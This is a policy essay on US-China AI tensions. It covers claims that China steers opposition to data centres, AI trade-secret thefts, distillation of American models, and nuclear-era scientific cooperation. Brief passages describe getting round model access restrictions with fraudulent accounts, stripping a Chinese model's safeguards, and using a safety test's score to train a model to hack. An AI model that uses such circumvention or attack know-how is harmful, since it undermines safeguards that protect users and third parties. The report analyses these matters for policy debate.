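Sam Lyman made the fullest case that foreigners are steering opposition to American AI, in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). The institute promotes bitcoin and American computing infrastructure, and Lyman was formerly Bessent's chief speechwriter. He describes three channels of influence. Chinese and Russian state media blame data centres for rising electricity bills, while China pays up to half the energy costs of its own data centres. Neville Roy Singham, an American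 businessman in Shanghai, funds a network of American non-profits that oppose data centres and chip export controls. Foundations with ties to foreign billionaires have given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups, some of which want to halt data centre construction.

The state media stories are easy to check because the outlets publish them under their own names. The billionaires' money is also real, but the main donors Lyman names are Swiss and British. He points out that one of their foundations paid for environmental work on China's overseas infrastructure programme, which is a tie to China but doesn't show that the foundation takes orders from it. His most direct link to Sanders's data centre moratorium bill is a $1.255 million grant from a Swiss donor's foundation. The grant went to the educational arm of a group that was one of more than 230 to sign a letter demanding a moratorium.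 Lyman leaves open whether the three channels coordinate.

The claim about Singham became stronger as people repeated it. Lyman first reports that Delhi police, in a case against an Indian news site, accused the Chinese government of being the network's "ultimate paymaster". In his conclusion, he calls the Chinese source of the money "judicially identified", although a police accusation is not a court's finding. Cotton then wrote that "various investigations have found" it. An American grand jury did begin examining Singham's finances in the summer of 2026, over alleged fraud and money laundering, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Congress backs Justice Dept. probe into alleged financial crimes of Shanghai-based businessman* (2026).

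Lyman's account of Xue contains mistakes. Lyman writes that Xue used the panel to repeat an argument against export controls that Xue had made less than three months earlier on CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster. The transcript contains no such argument, and by Lyman's own date the interview took place fourteen months before the panel. Lyman also says Xue called the controls "counterproductive", but that word comes from CGTN's summary of the interview. The mistakes matter because Lyman uses this argument to connect Xue with the Singham network.

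The report nevertheless led to a series of requests for investigations. On 4 June, Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two subcommittee chairmen asked the FBI director and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign influence on opposition to data centres. *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026) noted that the reports behind the request did not establish that foreign governments had coordinated directly with particular American campaigns. When asked on 4 June whether he was worried about Chinese funding, Trump said he was not.

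Cotton's letter to the Justice Department followed on 10 June. It cites the Sanders panel as part of the campaign against data centres and calls two of the four speakers "Chinese government affiliates" (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to DOJ*, 2026). Cotton also complained that prosecutors had charged nobody in the network under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign interests to register. In July, six House members asked the department to examine whether groups that lobby on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under that law (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). In September, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, who chair the House committees on taxation and on China, urged the tax agency to investigate China-linked money behind the opposition to data centres (Nomani and Mizell, *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI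 data centers race*, 2026).

The best evidence of covert Chinese activity came from OpenAI. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, that the company had banned. The people behind one group probably worked for a private company that had provincial governments in China as clients. They posed as Americans and produced posts blaming data centres for household electricity costs. Most of the posts drew little or no reaction. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, saw no signs that the operation had succeeded, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). This finding is more believable because OpenAI needs data centres and would gain from discrediting their opponents.

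More such activity has since come to light. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) described a bot farm on X in August. But Graphika, a company that analyses social media, found that Americans were leading the online opposition, according to the University of Georgia's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*. Graphika had seen no organised or large-scale foreign campaign, apart from a network of accounts that sometimes mentioned US technology companies and some Facebook pages that may exist only to make money. The Heritage Foundation's *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* still urges policymakers to counter Chinese amplification. That is reasonable even if the amplification has little effect, because people are entitled to know when an account posing as a neighbour is run from China.

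| Claim | Evidence offered | How well it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state media attack US data centres | Published articles and videos | Well |
| Covert Chinese accounts do the same | Account and posting data from OpenAI | Well, but with little sign of effect |
| Foreign money reaches groups that oppose data centres | Tax filings and grant lists | Well, though much of it is European |
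| Beijing directs those groups | Funding ties, similar messages, a police accusation in India | Weakly |
| AI safety researchers serve Beijing | Xue's and Zeng's posts and media appearances | Not at all for Americans; it shows official ties for Xue and Zeng |

### From "suits Beijing" to "serves Beijing"

The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* went further than Lyman and said that Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" the campaign against data centres through Sanders. A moratorium probably would suit Beijing. How much that says about the people who want one depends on how many others want the same thing for reasons of their own. In terms of probability,

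odds after = odds before × P(view | agent) ÷ P(view | not an agent)

where the odds are those that a person is a Chinese agent, before and after one learns of their view. A Gallup poll found that 71 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. Even if every agent opposed them too, learning that someone does so would multiply the odds by at most 1 ÷ 0.71, or about 1.4. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one American in 100,000 is an agent. The chance for an opponent of data centres would then be at most 1.4 in 100,000.

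A rarer view would be stronger evidence that someone is an agent. If only 5 percent of people wanted American scientists to work with China on AI, holding that view could multiply the odds by up to 20, but the chance that the person was an agent would still be only 1 in 5,000. Secret payments or instructions would be much stronger evidence, because very few people who are not agents receive them.

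Judging people by whose interests their views serve would also discredit people on the other side. Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* reports that a group backed by technology industry figures paid influencers to present China as a threat, but most Americans who worry about China do not work for technology companies. Lyman once worked for Riot Platforms, a digital asset and AI infrastructure company, and his conclusions suit that industry. The mistakes in his report are a better reason to doubt it than his former employer.

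Lyman's argument about the two Chinese guests is stronger. Xue and Zeng work for institutions that depend on the Chinese state, and openly criticizing its policies could have serious consequences for them. Zeng has praised China's approach to AI ethics in *China Daily*, a party newspaper, using one of Xi's foreign policy slogans. On the panel, Xue conceded that Chinese regulation had "weaknesses and problems" but named none, and neither man mentioned the state's use of AI for surveillance or censorship. Xue had probably prepared some of his answers, since Tsinghua's version, the Institute for AI International Governance's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), includes a question that Sanders does not ask in the Pekingnology transcript.

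Listeners therefore have good reason to be wary of what such guests say about Chinese policy, and especially of what they leave out. They have less reason to doubt technical claims they can check. For example, Zeng said his institute had identified 94 classes of AI safety threat, and other researchers can examine that list whatever they think of his employer. His call to stop superintelligence also fits awkwardly with Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which Lyman himself cites. The two men's official posts are part of the reason to talk to them, because an expert with no access to the government could not carry an argument back to it.

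### Effects on AI safety researchers

It is unclear how much these accusations have changed what AI safety researchers do. The evidence is anecdotal and mostly concerns AI research in general. The two American professors who told The Wire China about the caution around Chinese contacts did not describe a cancelled safety meeting, a funder that forbids Chinese partners or an employer that restricts staff by nationality.

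Neither the letters from Cotton and Gooden nor Lyman's report names any American AI safety researcher. Lyman comes closest with the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and has published a guide to opposing data centres. He classes its contribution as domestic.

The requests to the tax agency could still affect people the grant rules don't cover, because American charities rely on their tax exemption even if they take no federal money. An AI safety charity that argued for slower AI development and invited Chinese speakers might fear an inquiry, even if it had no foreign donors and expected to be cleared. Its lawyers might advise it to drop the speakers. This is an inference from how universities behaved after 2018, not an observed effect.

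Before the Beijing summit, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Trump and Xi to let top scientists share technical information and develop "AI redlines" about dangerous behaviour (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*). Permission from both governments would give participants in expert dialogues the official backing they now lack.

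## How much of the suspicion is justified?

There is good evidence that individuals and companies have taken American AI technology to China. In January 2026 a jury found that a former Google engineer had stolen the company's AI trade secrets, and in September three US agencies accused six Chinese developers of copying American models on a huge scale. But the engineer took files from Google's network, and the developers allegedly used customer accounts. The evidence of leaks through joint research is much weaker, and no leak through joint work on AI safety appears to have become public.

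### The case for suspicion

China is behind the United States in AI and wants to lead the world by 2030. Mahmood (2026), who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute think tank, told the House Select Committee on China that the country is short of capital, talent and advanced chips. In his view, China "must increasingly compete through illegitimate means".

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. An honest scientist in Shanghai may still have to hand over what an American colleague has told her, and no independent court would protect her if she refused. American researchers therefore gain little by asking whether a particular Chinese colleague can be trusted.

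People who hold this view add that waiting for proof has been expensive before. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened American phone networks. Small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it, as the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee recalled in a joint report of 20 November 2026. Forgoing a joint paper, they argue, is a much smaller loss.

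The point about the law is hard to dispute, but the state can only make people hand over what they have, so the danger depends at least as much on what people have access to as on where they live. A co-author who sees only material meant for publication has little to hand over, unlike an employee with access to a company's chip designs.

### Thefts from companies

There is a real case of an employee taking chip designs. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described the chips, networking hardware and software that Google uses to train large AI models. Meanwhile, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up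 and then founded another, telling investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a government talent plan in Shanghai and promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level.

The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In Chhabria's view, Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and Ding was sentenced to one day less than a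 year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The State Department nevertheless sanctioned his business network, five Chinese entities in all, in October (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

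The case shows that an engineer can take valuable AI technology from a leading American company for a Chinese start-up. It is weak evidence that Beijing arranged the theft, although an AI supercomputer in China might have been useful to the state regardless of who owned it. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that Google itself detected and reported the theft. But Google's controls were slow, because Ding could still download the files to his own computer in December 2023, a year and a half after he began copying them.

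Some thefts outside AI had closer links to governments or armed forces. According to the Justice Department, Chenguang Gong transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer, including some about technology for detecting missile launches, and received 46 months in prison. In a case that began in 2015, before the China Initiative, a judge convicted Hao Zhang of economic espionage over secrets from the chip company Avago. The Justice Department said that Tianjin University knew about the secrets and guided the defendants as they filed Chinese patents and set up a shell company. Chinese universities can therefore receive stolen technology, although the secrets in Zhang's case came from a company, not from joint research.

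### Hidden contracts and joint papers

The evidence about universities mostly concerns disclosure. About half of the NIH cases involved an undisclosed talent programme award, which funders are entitled to know about. But Emily Weinstein, then an analyst at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, said in 2021 that prosecutors were "usually assuming that espionage is the underlying thing" when people had broken other rules. A hidden Chinese contract could be a sign of spying, but a professor might also hide one to earn a second salary.

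Congressional investigators have examined joint US-Chinese papers. The House Select Committee on China's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025) describes more than 1,400 publications from Pentagon-funded projects with Chinese partners, about 800 written with Chinese defence entities. The Independent reported that they were published between June 2023 and June 2025. The committee's *Containment Breach* counts about 4,350 papers from the same two years with Department of Energy support and Chinese involvement. About 2,200 had partners in China's defence research and industrial base, including some of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the Chinese military.

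These totals are large enough to justify asking why the Pentagon was paying for research with Chinese weapons designers. They do not show how much useful knowledge was transferred, because a paper on crop disease counts as much as one on hypersonic flight. The $2.5 billion the committee cites is the funding for the projects behind the papers, and much of it presumably paid for work in American laboratories, although the committee claimed in its headline that billions of dollars funded China's "military apparatus".

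Working with someone evidently provides things that reading their papers does not, such as advice, equipment and knowledge of what has already failed. Chinese scientists who had relied on American co-authors published less in top journals after 2018, although they could still read everything the Americans published. The usual reply to suspicion, that anyone can read a published paper, including the Chinese military, is therefore true but incomplete. This difference supports keeping military laboratories out of sensitive projects, but it doesn't show that partners in ordinary projects are a threat.

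### Distillation

The newest accusations concern distillation, in which a developer copies the abilities of a stronger AI model by sending it a large number of questions and training another model to give similar answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but American companies forbid competitors to do this with their models.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models. The companies allegedly used resellers called "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this, which is a weaker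 claim than saying that it ordered the campaigns.

The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek continued to update V3, so the agencies may be right about the distillation but wrong about the dates.

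China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, saying that distillation was common practice and that Washington wanted an AI monopoly, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance". The Commerce Ministry is right that distillation is common. LawAI notes that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. But that does not answer the allegation about false accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three of the companies had held 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

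How much the copying helped is disputed. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert examined Anthropic's figures. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much, in his view. Moonshot and MiniMax had 16.4 million between them, and he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for each:

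16.4 million × 10,000 ≈ 160 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 ≈ 410 billion tokens

That is roughly 8 to 20 times the comparable training set for Olmo 3, an American model Lambert worked on, so it could have improved their models noticeably, but he did not think it was crucial. The best models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces the successful ones. The attempts must come from the model itself, so a developer cannot copy them from Claude. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the American AI company Zyphra, makes the same point and treats distilled data mostly as a starting point for training. The agencies may have classified evidence that these developers lack, but both developers train models themselves, and their explanation of why copying has limits is convincing.

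None of this requires an American co-author, so a ban on joint papers would not stop it. The accusation is more relevant to agreements between companies, because a developer that used false accounts to get round one set of terms might also cheat on an agreement about testing. American partners would therefore have good reason to insist on checks.

### Chinese models in American products

The joint House report of November 2026 concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its investigators found that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor use Chinese ones. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees accepted that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. They were more worried about dependence and about flaws that ordinary tests might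 miss. They also found Chinese military tenders that called for some of the same model families.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists recommendations including an American open-weight programme, systematic testing of Chinese models and a ban on using them in federal contract work. In August, while the inquiry was under way, Chinese experts had dismissed it in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) as politically driven. Politics probably played a part, but a buyer would want to know which model a product uses whatever the lawmakers' motives.

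Most seriously, the committees report that the newest model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, can build complete cyberattacks about as well as an American model whose developer had considered it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Chinese model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. This justifies suspicion of the product. It also gives Americans a reason to encourage Zhipu's engineers to test their models more carefully before release, which is hard to do without talking to them.

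### What AI safety research might give away

Safety methods can also make models more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop this method so that models would do what people want, and it also helped turn language models into products people would pay for.

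Tests can have the same double use. If a program can automatically score whether a model has broken into a practice computer, a developer can use that score as the reward in reinforcement learning and train the model to break in more often. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts had Claude grade answers against a written scoring guide, which shows that developers value good grading. Techniques that steer a model away from bomb-making can also steer it away from political topics such as Tiananmen Square. Anthropic says the accounts also used Claude to create "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions.

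Details of dangerous capabilities can also help attackers directly. Suppose one team finds prompts that get a model to write working attack code. Another team needs those prompts to check the result, but a criminal with a downloaded model could use them the same day.

The objection is sound in principle, but it does not show how much joint work adds. Researchers published the method of learning from human feedback, so a ban on joint papers would not have kept it from China. Lambert also considers Chinese laboratories' reinforcement learning systems excellent. The material a joint project can add is mostly unpublished, such as test questions, prompts and failed attempts.

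Withholding safety knowledge also carries a risk, because an unsafe Chinese model can do damage anywhere. The House report cites press accounts of an attacker who broke into several South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Nobody has measured whether shared safety work would prevent more harm of this kind than it would cause.

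### Why a broad screen flags mostly innocent people

Even if every theft described above were typical of those who steal, it would not follow that officials should screen scientists by birthplace or co-authors. When wrongdoing is rare, a broad screen flags mostly innocent people, because there are so many more of them to flag. What matters is

chance that a flagged person is guilty = guilty people flagged ÷ all people flagged

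Suppose that 20 of 100,000 researchers are passing secrets to China (both numbers are invented for illustration). One screen flags everyone with a Chinese birthplace or co-author. Another flags only people whose records show an undisclosed Chinese contract.

| Illustrative numbers | Birthplace or co-author | Undisclosed contract |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers flagged | 20,000 | 200 |
| Guilty people among them | 18 | 12 |
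| Guilty people missed | 2 | 8 |
| Flagged people who leaked nothing | 19,982 | 188 |
| Chance that a flagged person is guilty | 1 in 1,111 | 1 in 17 |

The broad screen catches 90 percent of the guilty, but more than 99.9 percent of the people it flags are innocent. If guilt were ten times as common, about 99 percent of them would still be innocent. The narrow screen misses more of the guilty, but investigators who use it waste far less time and frighten far fewer people.

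A security official could fairly answer that a flag is only a reason to look again, and that airports also search thousands of innocent passengers. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the second look involves. In the example, the broad screen is worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping one leak outweighs the harm of checking 1,111 people. Two-minute searches of public records would easily meet that condition if the secrets were important, but year-long suspensions like Gang Chen's almost certainly would not.

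NIH's inquiry doesn't contradict this, even though most of its cases turned up serious violations. It was following up mismatches in grant records, not researchers' birthplaces, and the violations were omissions, which are far more common than espionage.

### Does cutting ties slow China down?

The best recent evidence on China's dependence on American science comes from patents. In *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, Chen and Esposito (2026) translated the titles and abstracts of 6.7 million Chinese invention patents into English, searched 38 million earlier papers for the same scientific phrases, and calculated each country's share of the matches.

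| Scientific phrases in Chinese patents | 2000 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to papers from the United States | 32% | 17% |
| Matched to papers from China | 1% | 26% |
| New phrases that first appeared in the United States | 21% | 12% |
| New phrases that first appeared in China | 7% | 46% |

China overtook the United States on the broad measure in 2021 and was also ahead in AI by 2025. The United States kept a small lead in biotechnology, quantum technology and high-performance computing. Older ideas still came largely from the United States, where 41 percent of phrases more than ten years old had first appeared, compared with only 3 percent in China. But that knowledge has been public for years, so new restrictions cannot withdraw it.

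The broad measure probably exaggerates China's independence. Suppose an American paper introduced a phrase and 99 later papers repeated it, 60 of them Chinese. A patent containing the phrase would be counted as relying 60 percent on Chinese science, even if the inventor had learned the idea from the American paper. The figures for new phrases avoid this problem because they count only the first paper. But the study includes only papers in journals with an impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited. Most AI research appears at conferences, so the result for AI is less certain than the overall trend.

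The study also doesn't test the effects of restrictions. China became the leading source of new phrases in its own patents in 2017, before the China Initiative, so the initiative's investigations cannot have started the trend. They did slow some Chinese scientists, as the loss of top-journal papers shows. Cutting ties therefore probably weakens part of Chinese research for several years, but there is little reason to think it would hold back Chinese AI for long.

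Restricting co-authorship is one of the least promising ways to slow China down, because computer chips are harder to replace than ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Chip shortages have also made Chinese developers more inventive. Kyle Chan told the House Select Committee on China that they had turned to more efficient designs, such as models that use only some of their parameters at a time. Lambert expects limits on chip sales to have far more effect than limits on distillation, and Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that losing distillation would be only a temporary setback.

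Acting on suspicion may even help China with talent, which Mahmood lists among its weaknesses. More scientists of Chinese descent left the United States after the China Initiative began, and most of them went to China. Some would have gone anyway, but a policy that drives away even a few strong AI researchers gives China talent it lacks. With less cooperation, the United States would also learn less about Chinese work. Representative Deborah Ross warned in 2021 that a proposed ban on funding research in China would deprive the country of "all insight" into Chinese progress on AI. That was an exaggeration, since Chinese researchers publish a great deal, but researchers rarely describe in papers what they have tried and abandoned.

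### Where the two sides disagree

The main disagreement in this debate is about how much safety work gives away beyond what researchers publish. Hardly anyone defends stealing chip designs or hiding a contract from a funder. How much the work gives away probably depends on the employer. A professor who tests models already on sale has few secrets to reveal, but a safety researcher at a leading AI company may have access to unreleased models and training methods. Some of the danger in the Ding case applies to that researcher too, whatever their nationality.

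The other disagreement is about whether officials can write narrow rules that work. Those who want bans can point out that NSF tried and abandoned case-by-case safeguards, and that thousands of papers with defence-linked partners appeared while agencies were supposed to be monitoring such partnerships. University administrators cannot easily tell which Chinese institutes do military work, and a list is much simpler to apply. Opponents of bans reply that the old rules were vague and poorly enforced, so they were not a fair test of narrow rules. Both accounts fit the evidence, because nobody has compared how much leaks under each kind of rule.

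Better evidence will come slowly. One documented leak through a joint evaluation would considerably strengthen the case for a ban, but several years without a documented leak would weaken it only a little, because people who pass on secrets try to avoid detection.

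## What happened to technical contacts between nuclear rivals?

In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Both governments wanted the measurements and had agreed in advance what the visitors could do. Ten years later, American and Chinese weapons laboratories were working together, also with official permission, on ways to guard nuclear material. A political scandal in Washington ended that work in 1999, though nobody has shown that the collaboration leaked any secrets. Official approval helped such contacts begin, but it did not protect the Chinese exchange once Congress turned against it.

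Technical contacts between nuclear rivals are the closest precedents for cooperation on AI safety between American and Chinese researchers, because the nuclear scientists were trying to prevent disasters involving a technology their governments were competing to build.

### The Pugwash meetings

In July 1957, 22 scientists, four of them Soviet, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss how to avert nuclear war. No Western government had sent them. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the meeting, and a small committee of scientists chose the guests for later conferences.

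Pugwash had no special system for protecting secrets, so participants who knew any just had to obey the law at home. Their reputations were in more danger than the secrets were. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes how Western critics dismissed participants as naive or as communist "stooges", while the organisers watched for attempts by Moscow to use them. The organisers invited Western scientists from both left and right, including some with government ties, and were careful with the word "peace", which many in the West associated with Soviet propaganda. Eric Burhop, a left-wing physicist who had helped plan the first conference, stepped back to protect its reputation. In 1960, after a news story presented the next meeting as Eaton's, three American organisers published a letter clarifying his role, and the Federation of American Scientists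 reprinted it.

These precautions did not satisfy everyone. *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964), a staff report of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, reviewed Soviet attempts to influence the meetings. In *The First Pugwash*, the physicist Leo Szilard recalled a similar worry, that the Soviet guests would only repeat their government's public positions. He learned more from private conversations, in which a listener's expression could reveal what the listener was unable to say.

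The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Pugwash Conferences* credits the meetings with vital contributions to several treaties, including the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. The academy sponsored American participation, so it is not a neutral judge, and historians still disagree about how much influence the meetings had. The meetings did give Soviet scientists access to influential people. Adams recalled in *Reflections 1957-2003* that Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow, who were both working for President Kennedy weeks later, attended a meeting in Moscow in December 1960.

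### Locks that Washington wanted Moscow to copy

Permissive action links are locks that stop anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s. It also wanted the Soviet Union to have them, since a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that killed millions of Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would take up the idea. He explained what they were for but not how to build them.

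In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines why some attempts to share nuclear safety technology succeeded and others failed. His main cases are the Soviet Union and later Russia, which received American help, and China and Pakistan, from which the United States withheld weapon locks. Ding argues that the outcome depends on how complex the technology is. For a simple lock, a general description is enough, because the rival's engineers can work out the rest. A more advanced lock sits deep inside the weapon, where a thief cannot easily bypass it. Fitting one takes practical knowledge that is hard to write down, so engineers from the two countries have to work closely together. The helper may then reveal something about its own weapons, and the recipient may fear that the helper will learn how to disable the lock. Ding therefore argues that sharing advanced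 locks requires engineers who already know and trust each other.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that a lack of earlier contact hindered the United States from sharing nuclear weapon locks with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances favoured sharing. That is probably only part of the explanation, since RAND also notes that American officials feared better control over Pakistan's weapons would encourage the country to keep them closer to launch.

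In China's case, American officials refused to help before relations between the engineers could become an obstacle. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts that Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited China's test site as a private citizen in the early 1980s. His hosts asked for help with the locks, and he passed the request on to Washington. The Department of Energy replied that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. This was a cautious reading, because the treaty's ban on assistance is meant to prevent new nuclear states, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. American secrecy law was probably a more serious obstacle. By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China had obtained help with locks from Russia instead.

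### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate did not ratify the treaty because the two sides disagreed on how to check the size of a test. Soviet negotiators preferred seismic instruments, which record ground shaking from many miles away. The Americans preferred CORRTEX, a method that needs an electrical cable within 10 or 15 yards of the bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads through the rock, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the force of the explosion.

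The two governments agreed at their December 1987 summit to try out both methods. Their foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement in Moscow the following May. Each side would measure explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's test site, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

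The experiment limited what visitors could learn by measuring only the size of an explosion, which reveals little about how the bomb works. The $25 million American test was held only to demonstrate the monitoring. Even so, the visits produced valuable intelligence. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, one American participant said his side had never before seen Soviet yields or geological data from the site. Soviet scientists presumably learned things in Nevada too, but both governments had decided that getting the measurements was worth revealing some information.

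On the day of the second test, the White House said the experiments had demonstrated CORRTEX's effectiveness (Reagan Library, 1988). Nobody could have fully analysed the second test by then, so the statement was partly a negotiating position. But the experiment helped settle the dispute, and the two countries ratified the treaty in 1990. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, thought that getting to know the American physicists had mattered more than the measuring procedures, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. He later became Russia's minister of atomic energy, and his scientists started working with the American weapons laboratories in 1992.

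### Two laboratory exchanges

Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped start the exchanges with both Russia and China. He knows the subject better than almost anyone, but he is defending a policy he championed.

| | Exchange with Russia | Exchange with China |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1992 | Approved in 1994, joint projects from 1997 |
| Partner's past nuclear tests | 715 | About 45 |
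| Main American worry | Loss of weapons, material or experts after the Soviet collapse | Poorly guarded nuclear material and exports to other countries |
| Subjects | Basic science and nuclear security | Nuclear security, export controls and verification, but not weapons science |
| End | Largely over by the end of 2014 | 1999 |

The Energy Department backed the Russian exchange, and Congress was already paying to secure the former Soviet arsenal. The scientists used joint work in basic physics to build trust, then moved on to more sensitive questions, such as how to guard and track plutonium. They did not share weapon designs. Both sides had decades of experience, so neither seemed likely to learn much more than the other.

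Washington restricted its exchange with China more tightly because China had less experience and more to learn. In June 1994 Hecker made his case to Charles Curtis, the under secretary of energy, and in July Robert Einhorn of the State Department approved contacts in a letter. After visiting China that October, Hecker recommended that the exchange cover basic science, weapons safety and the security of nuclear material, but the State Department allowed only non-proliferation and related work. Officials from six government bodies, including the Pentagon and the National Security Council, oversaw the contacts. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating how to combine equipment for guarding and counting nuclear material in a single system.

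The officials had reason to be careful because the Americans had not always known whom they were dealing with. At a Washington reception in 1979, Agnew had dinner with a physicist he knew as K. C. Wang, unaware that Wang had led the experimental work on China's bomb. Yang Fujia, the Fudan University professor who arranged most of the early visits, had connections to the weapons programme that became widely known only through an obituary in 2022. During Hecker's visit in October 1994, his hosts' organisation tested a weapon without his knowing.

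The Americans were curious too. Three of the five who visited the Chinese test site in 1990 were associated with foreign intelligence analysis, and their hosts knew it.

Hecker believes that China wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than it wanted any particular secret. Its weapons scientists saw how the Americans linked computer models to experiments and recruited from universities, and they later rebuilt their own organisation along similar lines. Such learning is a real drawback of contact, and classification rules cannot prevent it because none of the information is classified. But the narrow exchange of the 1990s cannot have added much, because Chinese visitors had been touring American laboratories since the 1970s and thousands of Chinese students were at American universities.

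### The Cox Report

The exchange ended because of a congressional inquiry. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to find out whether two American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee also began investigating espionage at the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, an advanced American warhead for submarine missiles, and some information about six other warheads. The committee concluded that China had stolen the designs of America's most advanced nuclear weapons and could use them in its next generation of missiles.

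Working for the director of central intelligence, a panel of experts under Admiral David Jeremiah examined the evidence and agreed in April 1999 that China had obtained classified information by spying, and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than copied American warheads. Scholars at Stanford University found factual errors in the Cox Report and called some of its conclusions unwarranted.

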